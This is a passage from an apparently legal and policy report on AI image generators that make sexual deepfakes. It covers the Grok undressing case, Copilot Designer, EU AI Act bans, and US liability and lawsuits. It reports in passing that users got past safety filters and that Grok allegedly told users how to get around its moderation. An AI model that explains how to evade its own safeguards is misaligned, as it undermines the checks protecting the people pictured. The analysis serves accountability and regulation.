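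Canada's privacy commissioner accepted in June that xAI and X now had several layers of safeguards, but found that the companies hadn't shown how well these worked. The commissioner had recommended suspending the tool until the safeguards were ready, and the companies declined (Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). xAI finished its privacy impact assessment, a study of the tool's risks to people's personal information, only in March 2026. Grok Imagine had been on the market for eight months by then, according to Mondaq.

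X gave its fullest public account on 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued its parent company, SpaceX. It said classifiers now check every prompt before Grok makes an image and every output afterwards (Pulso's *X refuerza medidas contra deepfakes sexuales de menores en Grok*). X also said it keeps testing the safeguards, acts against the accounts responsible and notifies the authorities. The ban on undressing real people applies to all users worldwide, but Grok still allows some nudity of fictional adults.

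This is roughly the design a mass-market product should have had from the start. X claims to have "acted promptly" in January, which is hard to reconcile with its own dates. Virginia alleges that moderation is still inconsistent and that Grok sometimes told users how to get around it. X could answer much of this by publishing failure rates for the app, the website and the public account, with the number of attempts used to calculate each rate.

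### Who knew, who could act, and how long it took

| | Copilot Designer | ChatGPT | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known warning | Microsoft's own engineer, about December 2023 | Mindgard, May 2026 | The companies' own awareness, 28 December 2025 |
| Who could act | Microsoft on the app and its checks; OpenAI on the model | OpenAI | xAI and X, under the same owner |
| First known change | About three months | Within weeks, but Mindgard got round it | 12 days, for the limit to paying users |
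| Broader change | None confirmed; Microsoft blocked certain prompts | After the BBC's questions; variations still worked | 17 days on the public account, longer elsewhere |

The first-warning dates make the delay by xAI and X look shorter. It was over four months if counted from the coalition's request for an investigation in August 2025. The three failures also differed in scale. Jones and Mindgard showed that a fault existed, while the abuse on X was already happening in public and involved real people.

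Split responsibility explains some of the delay at Microsoft, where Jones went back and forth between two companies that each had a reason to see the problem as the other's. It can't explain the delay at X, where the same owner controlled the model, the app and the network and could have turned editing off in minutes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok posted 3 million sexualised images after its count began on 29 December, when the companies already knew about the abuse.

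OpenAI also controlled everything it needed to fix the filter. It seems to have had no one who read the report in May and kept testing variations until the fix worked. That problem is cheaper to fix than the others, and OpenAI has less excuse for it than a small company would.

In all three cases, the company did more after journalists or governments began asking questions. Some of this may be coincidence, because companies rarely publish the dates of quiet repairs. But a victim can't count on the BBC reporting her case. A deployer should measure its response time from the first credible warning, including one from its own staff, and record when it limited the function and when the repair passed a new test.

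## Judging whether a product meets EU law

A company that leaves a known bypass open for days, as X did with Grok, could now be breaking EU law for that reason alone. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. They cover AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and those that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, including to companies based outside the EU that offer their products there.

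### Which company is the provider

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even free of charge. Who trained the model makes little difference. A greeting-card company that builds an image feature on OpenAI's API and sells it as its own is the provider of that feature. The Act also calls the company a "downstream provider" because it builds a model into its own system. By the same reasoning, Microsoft is the provider of PowerPoint's image generator even when the user selects Flux.

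Under the AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses a system under their own authority, such as an advertising agency that makes pictures in PowerPoint for its clients. The agency breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It doesn't break the ban by making posters with a badly filtered tool, even if the tool accidentally produces a nude. The provider is responsible for having a decent filter.

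Private users are mostly outside the Act. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, and *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a guide by the Irish law firm William Fry, points to a separate exemption in Article 2(10). The prohibition covers someone who sells fake nudes but not a teenager who makes one of a classmate at home, although The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images* reports that it applies to anyone using the apps for this purpose.

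The teenager's case is a matter for criminal law, which still varies between countries. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes a directive on violence against women that will make part of this conduct a crime across the EU from 2027. The directive covers people who produce or alter intimate material and then make it accessible to the public. Someone who keeps a fake nude on their phone may not be covered, although national law can go further. CSAM is already illegal in every member state.

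### Which pictures the bans cover

Article 5(1)(ba), on NCII, covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the regulation, lists the intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae.

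The ban covers nude images in which the person looks real, even if the setting is implausible, such as the surface of the moon. It does not cover cartoons or nudes of invented people. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, explains that a face, a name, a location or an online identifier can make someone identifiable, so cropping out the head may not be enough to avoid the ban.

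Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, including many of the Grok images that led to the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarises a Politico report, cites fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. A generator that made the same pictures today probably wouldn't breach Article 5(1)(ba), unless the bikini left the buttocks bare.

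Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, gave Soares another example that the definition misses: AI pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs. Some women would experience these as a serious violation of privacy. A company that copied its policy from Article 5 would permit both kinds of edit and could face claims under data protection law or national laws on privacy and dignity, which the regulation leaves in place.

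Article 5(1b) lets a user edit an existing nude, for example by brightening it or replacing its background, if the edit doesn't expose more of the person's intimate parts or change the nature of the sexual activity. An edit that exposes more counts as manipulation, even if the original photo already showed some intimate parts.

Consent has to be explicit and specific to each picture, so a woman who agreed to one nude edit hasn't agreed to the next.

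Article 5(1)(bb) covers CSAM and uses the definition in the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. The child doesn't have to be identifiable or even real, and consent is irrelevant. The only exception is the "without right" defence in national law, which can also protect red teaming. But the directive's definition centres on sexual organs and sexually explicit conduct, so a bikini edit of a child may fall outside this ban too, which is a good reason for a deployer to make its own rule much stricter than the law.

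Neither ban covers gore or faked political events. The AI Act relies mainly on marking to deal with deceptive images. Article 50 requires providers to mark generated pictures in a form that software can detect, and products on sale before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Standard editing functions that only assist the user are exempt. A company can show that its marks work by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

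### When an ordinary image generator is illegal

Almost any good image model could draw a nude if nothing stopped it. According to Recital 12, the ban should not prevent providers from developing a system's technical capabilities. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the law if it offers a system intended to make the banned material, or one that foreseeably makes such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

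**Intended purpose.** Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The apps disguised as pet-photo editors are an easy case because they were advertised as tools for making sexual deepfakes. The provider of a nudify site can claim that it is intended for consenting adults. Under Recital 12, the site would then be expected to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture, which a box ticked by the uploader doesn't provide.

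After Grok was used to undress people in photos, the provider of an editor that accepts photos of people can hardly claim that such attempts weren't reasonably foreseeable. The provider of a generator that takes no uploads has a better argument about private individuals, since the generator usually can't reproduce their faces. That argument is weaker for film stars, and the provider can't argue that attempts to generate CSAM were unforeseeable.

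The regulation doesn't define a "reproducible" outcome. A sensible reading is that someone who follows the same steps can expect to get a banned picture within a modest number of tries. A method that works for most people who copy it from a forum would clearly qualify, but one stray nude in a million ordinary requests wouldn't. Low success rates are harder to judge. If a method works 2% of the time and the tries are independent, about 64% of people who try it 50 times will get at least one banned picture (1 − 0.98^50).

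**No significant technical modification.** Someone who rewords a prompt or uploads a different photo hasn't modified the system. Retraining an open-weight model to remove its refusals probably is a significant modification. Deleting the line of code that runs a separate safety checker may not be, which is a risk for anyone who releases a model with a detachable filter. A company that runs the model on its own servers can rarely argue that a user modified the system, because its users can't modify anything.

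**Reasonable and adequate safeguards.** Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" banned material. Under the less strict wording of Recital 12, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. A filter can therefore fail occasionally without making the product illegal, but the provider must be able to show how well it works.

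The state of the art also changes. In January, ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the plain requests that Reuters reporters used to get sexualised pictures from Grok. A product that let users digitally undress a colleague with such a request today would be well behind its competitors. Recital 12 lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, but William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on its terms of service alone.

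What is reasonable depends on the system and how the provider distributes it, so the law may require less of an open-weight model's developer than of a company running a hosted app. Recital 12 doesn't lower the standard for a company just because it is small.

**Correction of misuse.** The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that somebody reports, including ways around the filter. Even an excellent filter at launch is therefore not enough if the provider ignores complaints. The regulation sets no deadline for corrections. A provider that blocks only the reported wording, as Mindgard believes OpenAI did at first, has a weak claim to have corrected the misuse.

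### What the model's developer owes the provider

Article 5 covers AI systems, and under the Act a model normally becomes a system only when someone adds an interface or builds it into a product. The developer of a licensed model has separate duties if the model is a "general-purpose AI model". The Commission's 2025 guidelines include large text-to-image models in this category.

Under Article 53, the developer must give downstream providers documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for them to meet their own obligations. The Act's list of minimum contents includes acceptable uses, input and output formats, and information about training data, but not the failure rates of a safety filter. A downstream provider can argue that a known weakness in refusing nude edits is a limitation the developer should disclose, but it is safer to require that disclosure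 in the contract.

Regulation 2026/1744 introduced a better duty, but almost no image generator will benefit from it. Under the revised Article 25, when someone else turns a company's AI system into a "high-risk" system, the company must tell the new provider about known failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The high-risk category covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices, but not normally photo editing. It is odd that the law guarantees this information to a recruitment company but not to a company trying to make a photo editor comply with an outright ban.

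Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 of the AI Act unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company running an exempt model on its own servers may receive no documentation, but it must still comply fully with Article 5.

### A photo editor with ten million users

Suppose a company offers a photo editor under its own name to ten million people in the EU. The company licenses the model through an API, and the editor refuses to make nude edits of real people. Someone then posts a way around this restriction on a public forum. If 1,000 users each try it three times, and each try has an independent 50% chance of working, about 875 of them will get at least one banned picture (1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%).

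The company is the provider of the image editor. The editor isn't intended for undressing people in photos, but this outcome is foreseeable, and anyone can reproduce it without modifying the editor. Whether the product meets EU law therefore depends on its safeguards.

| Question | What decides it | Evidence the company should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Is undressing people the intended purpose? | What the advertisements and app-store page promise | Dated copies of both |
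| Was the outcome foreseeable? | Whether users can upload photos of people | A written risk assessment from before launch |
| Is it reproducible? | How often the published method works for people who copy it | Number of attempts and successes, with the model version |
| Were the safeguards adequate? | How well the filter worked at the setting in use, compared with the best available | Test results for NCII and CSAM separately; the developer's documentation; a record of who changed the setting and why |
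| Did the company correct the misuse? | Time from the first credible report until the method and its variations stopped working | Dated records of the report, the restriction, the repair and the new test |

The company should be able to defend itself if it had tested the filter properly, checked every edited picture, switched off edits to photos of people within hours of the first report, and restored that feature only after a new test. The ban concerns the quality of the safeguards, though this may seem hard on the 875 people in the pictures, who can still use national law.

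If the company had instead loosened the filter after complaints about holiday photos and hadn't tested the new setting, its safeguards would probably have been inadequate even before anyone posted the bypass. A company with a good filter could also fail to comply if the report sat unread for six weeks, because it would have done nothing to correct known misuse. A ten-day repair is harder to judge, and much would depend on whether the company turned off the affected function in the meantime.

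The company could have added its own output check and could always have turned off editing, so it can't defend itself on the grounds that only the developer can retrain the model. If the developer concealed the weakness, that should count in the company's favour when an authority sets a fine, because the Act requires authorities to consider negligence and efforts to limit the harm.

William Fry recommends keeping much the same records as the table lists, and advises companies that use other firms' generators to have their suppliers confirm the safeguards. The number of tests also matters here, because a few hundred failed attempts to make the generator undress someone would be poor evidence that a product with ten million users is safe.

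### The draft guidelines

On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the two bans apply, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and will complement its guidelines on the AI Act's older prohibitions, which date from February 2025. Neither set of guidelines binds the courts, but national authorities will probably follow the final version closely.

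A provider should read the draft alongside recital 12 and comment on anything that would leave its own case undecided. The final guidelines would be most useful if they included a worked example with numbers for how often a bypass has to work before it is reproducible and how quickly a hosted service has to close it. A company shouldn't wait for the final text before testing its filter, because the ban already applies.

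### Who enforces the bans, and what they can cost

The European Commission's AI Office supervises a generator when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the product and the general-purpose model behind it. It also supervises any generator built into a platform or search engine that the EU has designated as "very large", which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Office therefore supervises Grok on X and Muse Image in Instagram, as well as ChatGPT, because OpenAI trained the model behind it.

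A national authority supervises the photo editor because its model comes from another company and the editor isn't a very large platform. PowerPoint may have two supervisors. The AI Office supervises it when Microsoft's own MAI-Image generates the picture, but a national authority would seem to take over when the user picks Flux from the same menu. Regulators may avoid this split by treating the whole feature as one system.

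The AI Office can demand documents, inspect premises, order a company to give access to its system, and have a product withdrawn from the market. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. If a company ignores an order, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual sales of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a product, the office has up to four months to say whether it will act, which is a long time when people are sharing a way to bypass the product's safety filter.

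The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. If the photo editor's owner has 100 staff and a worldwide annual turnover of €40 million, the most it could pay is €2.8 million.

Companies that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized group have their own category in the regulation, which gives them the gentler rule for most offences but not for breaking the bans. A medium-sized company with sales of €50 million can be fined at most €3.5 million for breaking a ban. If it hires enough people to leave that group, the maximum rises to €35 million on the same sales. Authorities have to keep fines proportionate, so the jump may matter less in practice.

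Victims can complain to the competent authority. The Commission says individuals and organisations can also enforce the bans directly in court, and it has set up an online complaint tool for systems that the AI Office supervises.

### The Digital Services Act and Grok

Seck and Maier explain that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, helps against sexual deepfakes only when people share them on a platform. Every platform must remove illegal content once it becomes aware of it. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the risk of gender-based violence. They must do this every year and before they introduce an important new feature.

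This duty fits the Grok case well. X had let people edit each other's photos in public replies, so the risk came from combining the generator with the network. A proper assessment before launch would have had to consider what strangers might do with photos women had posted of themselves for other reasons. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection regulators, add that a platform that identifies such risks will probably also need a data protection impact assessment. xAI completed its privacy assessment of Grok Imagine about eight months after launch.

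The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the DSA in January 2026, soon after the images began to spread. Ireland's Data Protection Commission also began a formal inquiry into the creation and sharing of the images, The Journal reports. The European Commission's announcement of 2 December contains no finding or fine in the Grok case, so X still faces an open-ended investigation nearly a year after the events. The product has changed several times in the meantime.

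The new bans don't cover the January images, because they didn't apply until December. They do cover what Grok generates now, including pictures made on its separate website and app and never posted on X. The DSA does little about those pictures, and Grok's restrictions worked worst on them.

The DSA and the AI Act will overlap in future cases. For a generator inside a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the risk assessment and audit that the DSA already requires. The AI Office can still investigate under the AI Act, but it must consider fines already imposed for the same conduct. Meta, for example, would be wise to include its Muse Image test results in its DSA risk assessment, because the AI Office is likely to read that first.

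The Commission is also using the DSA against companies that help people find nudify apps. On the day the bans began, it sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking how they assess and reduce the risk. tv3.lt's *ES uždraudė DI sistemas, kurios be žmonių sutikimo kuria seksualizuotas klastotes* points out that such a request can lead to an investigation and a fine, but isn't a finding that anyone has broken the law.

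### Is the standard too vague?

"This is not a strict prohibition," Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares in June. Berdaï's point was that legality depends on a system's intended purpose and how people use it, not on the technology itself. A company that wants to comply has no failure rate to aim for and no deadline for repairs. It might block every photo with a person in it, or do very little and hope that no authority objects.

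A fixed legal limit on the failure rate would become outdated. A 1% limit, for example, would have been demanding a few years ago but is far too lax for the largest products today. Companies could also meet the limit by choosing easy tests, since the measured rate depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Making companies liable for every failure would be simpler, but it would punish careful and careless companies alike, as AlgorithmWatch warned before the ban.

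The vagueness does little harm in clear cases, such as a nudify site or an editor with no output check. It matters most for companies that have made an honest effort but whose filters still let some prohibited images through. They need guidance on what to test and how to count the results, and the word "demonstrably" in recital 12 gives the Commission a good basis for providing it. Until the Commission does so, a company that publishes its test results and repair times will be in a much stronger position than one that only describes its filter as robust.

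### Are the national authorities ready?

Some EU countries' AI regulators don't exist yet, although the deadline for appointing them was August 2025. Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed theirs when the bans began, and the appointments in another eleven countries were temporary, according to UA.News. Soares found in June that many authorities lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. Ireland, by contrast, has passed a law and designated 15 authorities, although a victim may struggle to work out which to approach.

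The gap matters more for a medium-sized app built on a licensed model, like the photo editor, than for the biggest products, most of which the AI Office supervises. If the company behind the editor were based in Vienna, no Austrian authority could investigate it today. An authority in another country where the app is available could still act, and a victim could go to court, but both are slower and more expensive than a complaint to a regulator at home. The Commission could eventually take Austria to court for the delay (krone.at's *KI-Deepfakes*), but that would take even longer.

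### Nudify sites were still online

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudify websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reports that the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to each site. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The Austrian Greens' press release about the same research (Grüne, 2026) gives the last figure as five.

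One day is too short to judge the law, because regulators can't start proceedings until it applies. But these sites should be the easiest to act against, since they advertise the banned function, and regulators had known since July when the law would apply. If most of the sites are still open to EU visitors next summer, the objection will be much stronger.

Blocking a website may achieve little if its owner can open another within hours. The companies the sites depend on are easier to reach. All ten sites used Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, eight let users log in with a Google account, and at least five took payments through services such as Visa, Mastercard or PayPal. The AI Act's bans don't target these suppliers. The DSA covers some of them, and the rest would have to act voluntarily or under other laws.

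The journalists' method has a weakness as a check on mainstream products. They used an invented person to avoid abusing a real one, but a nude of an invented person is legal. Testing with a consenting volunteer has the same problem, because consent makes the picture legal too. Both tests can show that a site makes no effort to find out who is in the photo, but not how a more careful product treats a photo of someone who hasn't agreed.

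Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full access to how these services process photos or a legally protected way to test them with donated images. The AI Office can already demand access and explanations for the large generators. It could use that power to run the same test on every major photo editor sold in the EU and publish the results.

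## Judging liability in the United States and the United Kingdom

No federal law in the United States sets a standard for an image generator's filter. Victims and regulators there rely mostly on older consumer protection and injury laws, which courts have barely begun to apply to generated pictures. The United Kingdom now specifically criminalizes supplying nudification tools, but its main online safety law doesn't cover every generator.

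### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is the main US federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). According to The Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the law's criminal part applies to anyone who knowingly shares, or threatens to share, harmful intimate images without consent, whether real or generated. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a phone doesn't commit this offence.

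The company that runs the generator usually doesn't either, because an app that returns a picture to one user has hardly published it. Grok is a closer case, since its own account posted the pictures publicly. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the company knowingly published them, which is difficult when software posts thousands of images an hour and nobody looks at them first.

The Act takes its definition of intimate images from a 2022 federal law. That definition centres on uncovered private parts and sexual conduct, so most of Grok's bikini edits would probably fall outside it. The Legal 500, however, counts pictures of someone wearing only underwear as intimate.

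Online platforms have a separate duty to give people a way to report intimate images shared without consent, and to remove those images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Federal Trade Commission [FTC], 2026). The FTC has enforced this duty since 19 May 2026. The civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

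The duty covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for content from users (IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). X and Instagram clearly qualify, but a greeting-card app that shows each picture only to the person who asked for it doesn't. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC has sent warning letters to 12 nudify websites, so the agency evidently thinks the Act can cover some of them. A site without a public gallery could dispute that it is covered.

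The removal duty doesn't cover the quality of a filter, so a platform could meet every deadline while its own generator kept producing new abuse. The 48 hours start only when somebody finds the picture and reports it. At the rate The New York Times estimated for Grok in January, the account would have posted about 400,000 more sexualised images of women in that time. A user who repeats the same prompt also gets a slightly different picture, not an identical copy, so the victim may have to report it separately.

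### Consumer protection and state laws

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Deception is the simpler claim, because if a company advertises that its editor never undresses real people and its own tests show otherwise, the FTC doesn't have to decide how good a filter should be.

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A woman who has never used the product can't avoid having a stranger upload her photo, and letting that stranger undress her in it has no benefit. But a company could argue that she isn't its consumer, and that the millions of harmless edits also count as benefits. The second argument is weak if the company could have blocked the sexual edits and kept almost all the harmless ones.

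States have been quicker to act against xAI, Grok's developer. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in January, on the day Governor Gavin Newsom called for one. Bonta's office hasn't announced a result. The Jerusalem Post reports that Baltimore sued in March under its own consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in November. These cases may matter more than individual lawsuits because a public authority can seek changes that protect everyone, including people who don't know a fake picture of them exists.

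Almost every US state has criminal laws on deepfakes, but most of them target the person who makes or shares the image. Texas is one of the states that also regulate the tool. Its general AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

A nudify app might break that rule, but a mass-market generator that also makes ordinary images almost certainly wouldn't, however poor its filter. The Texas law also protects a company when somebody else uses its system in a prohibited way, or when the company discovers the violation through its own red teaming. The law therefore encourages testing, but it requires far less of companies than the EU ban, which covers foreseeable results as well as intended ones.

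### Who provided the picture?

A victim who sues the company instead of the user has to overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. The section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another" content provider. If a user makes a fake nude with separate software and posts it on X, Section 230 will normally protect X from a lawsuit over the post.

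The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. With an AI picture, the user chose the victim, supplied the photo and wrote the instruction, but the company's model generated the body.

xAI could argue that the user provided everything that made the picture abusive. Grok offers the same empty prompt box to somebody who wants a birthday card, and it did nothing until a user asked. On this view an image generator is a more powerful photo editor, and nobody would say that the maker of an ordinary photo editor had created its customers' pictures.

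Ashley St. Clair, an American influencer who is suing xAI over sexual deepfakes, takes the opposite position. She argues in her complaint that "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation", according to The Verge Today (2026). When a user types "remove her clothes", the model, not the user, creates the naked body, which is the part of the image that harms the woman pictured.

In 2008, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Roommates.com, a site for people seeking flatmates, had no protection from liability for questions that made users state discriminatory preferences, because it had helped to develop that content. The site kept its protection for a comment box in which users could write what they liked.

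An image generator creates new content from an instruction, and that content makes the result abusive, whereas the comment box, though it looks like a prompt box, published people's words unchanged. St. Clair's argument therefore seems the better one. It is even stronger if the product rewrites the prompt before generating the image, because the company then also supplies some of the written instructions.

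No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 protects xAI from liability for Grok's images. Several cases could settle the question, including a lawsuit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned photos of them into CSAM (Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). A win for xAI would not block federal criminal charges, which Section 230 doesn't affect.

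If a court treats the picture as the developer's creation, a photo app that licenses the model might argue that it merely passed on information provided by another company. Section 230 could then protect the app but not the developer, even if the app had loosened the filter. A victim could answer that the app helped develop the picture by choosing the filter setting, or that the lawsuit concerns the app's own design and not anything it published. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit accepted that kind of design argument in a case against Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed.

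### St. Clair v. xAI

St. Clair, who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, and the case moved to federal court almost immediately, according to her lawyers' announcement, C.A. Goldberg's *Filed* (2026). She had told Fortune (2026) that X users were turning pictures from her profile into sexual ones. She claims that Grok is a public nuisance and "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and she asked the court to stop xAI from making more deepfakes of her.

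The design claim is partly a way around Section 230, which protects X from claims that treat it as a publisher, such as a claim that it should have removed a post. A claim that Grok should have refused to make the picture concerns the product itself and would exist even if nobody had posted the picture.

xAI responded with its own lawsuit in Texas, arguing that St. Clair had violated its terms of service by suing in New York. On 20 October a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss that suit (Clough (2026), in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). The decision lets xAI's claim continue but doesn't mean that xAI has won it. It also has no bearing on whether Grok's filter was good enough.

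### The Doe class action

A South Carolina woman using the name Jane Doe filed a proposed class action against xAI in a federal court in California on 23 January. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the complaint. Doe had posted a photo of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a bikini. It stayed up for three days, and more than a hundred people viewed it. She says X refused to remove it.

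The complaint makes eleven claims, including negligence, product liability, public nuisance, invasion of privacy and defamation. It alleges that xAI abandoned industry-standard safeguards and didn't do appropriate red teaming. It also quotes xAI's published instructions to Grok, under which the chatbot had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a separate policy applied. These instructions are useful evidence for Doe because they are public, so she doesn't need a leaked document or a confidential test to show how xAI instructed Grok.

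The lawsuit now has four plaintiffs, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Three use X, including a New Jersey man whose shirtless photo Grok altered. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Those pictures never appeared on X, so the part of her case that concerns xAI depends entirely on what Grok should have refused to generate.

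xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to northern Texas, where X's terms require users to sue. It said the three X users had clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and had continued to use their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens, and that one of the plaintiffs had joined in 2009 under terms that didn't bind users to later changes.

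On 28 September Pitts declined to pause or transfer the case (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). The case can therefore continue in California, but the court hasn't decided whether xAI is liable or whether the plaintiffs can represent a class of victims.

These arguments about terms of service matter less for most other generators. Someone whose ex-boyfriend uploads her photo to a chatbot may never have opened an account there, in which case she wouldn't have agreed to sue in a particular court or to limit what the company owes her.

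A newer proposed class action alleges that xAI also trains Grok on the abusive images it generates (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). If the plaintiff proved this, xAI would find it much harder to blame the user, because the company would have used those images to build its product.

### How a court could judge the filter

In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care, while in a design-defect case it looks at the product. Rules differ between states, but the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* discusses St. Clair's lawsuit as a test of this approach.

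A victim suing under product liability law has to overcome two objections before a court considers the filter. The first is that this law developed around physical goods, and some courts still doubt that software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, at least where they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. The second is that product liability deals mainly with physical injury and damaged property, while most victims of fake nudes suffer distress, humiliation or lost work. This is one reason the Doe complaint also includes privacy and defamation claims.

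**Foreseeable misuse.** A company can be liable for a use it forbids if it should have expected that use. In July xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used "misleading" prompts to get past Grok's safeguards and make sexual images of adults and minors. xAI wants damages and a lifetime ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, calls the suit the first of its kind.

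The lawsuit supports xAI's argument that a determined user is to blame. But xAI also told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI brings first-of-its-kind lawsuit against Grok user*. Given these figures, no company could plausibly say it hadn't expected people to misuse an image generator, so foreseeability is the easiest part of a victim's case.

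The plaintiff could propose a reasonable alternative design, such as a check on every finished picture, a rule against sexual edits of real people, or the removal of photo editing. The court would weigh the harm the design would prevent against its drawbacks.

The earlier example of a product with 10 million daily requests shows how this might work. Lowering the filter's threshold prevented 400 prohibited images a day and wrongly refused another 99,900 requests. If each wrong refusal causes a user 10 cents' worth of trouble, the stricter setting causes about $25 worth of trouble for each prohibited image it prevents. A jury would surely value the harm of one fake nude at more than that. The answer could be different for graphic violence.

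The plaintiff also has to show that the alternative filter would probably have prevented the picture she is suing over, which may be harder. Suppose the filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent. It would have a 95% chance of stopping a person who tried once, but only about a 36% chance of stopping a person who tried 20 times (0.95^20). In the second case, a court that requires proof that something is more likely than not could find that the filter wouldn't have helped her.

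If the proposed filter misses only 1% of attempts, it would stop the persistent user about 82% of the time, which is enough. Removing the function would stop nearly everyone. So the number of attempts behind a picture can decide the case, and usually only the company's logs record that number. If a company deletes its logs after receiving a complaint, the court may hold the missing records against it.

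Other companies' filters are good evidence of what is possible. In January, Grok's main competitors refused plain requests that Grok carried out. Someone harmed by a casual user's request could therefore point to those filters and wouldn't need an expert to invent a new safeguard.

A company can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had radios at the time. But a company with an average filter can fairly point out that a competitor's stricter filter might refuse far more harmless requests. Few companies publish how often their filters block harmless requests, so both sides would probably have to commission tests.

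Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later repair of a filter to prove negligence or a defect, but she can use it to show that the repair was feasible if the company denies that. Companies that may worry about appearing to admit a defect therefore have little legal reason to leave a known bypass open during legal review.

### When another company trained the model

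A developer that offers its model through an API resembles a component supplier, and a photo app that uses the model resembles the seller of the finished product. Under the usual American rule, the seller is responsible for defects in the whole product, including any that came from a component. The supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product and the integration made the product defective.

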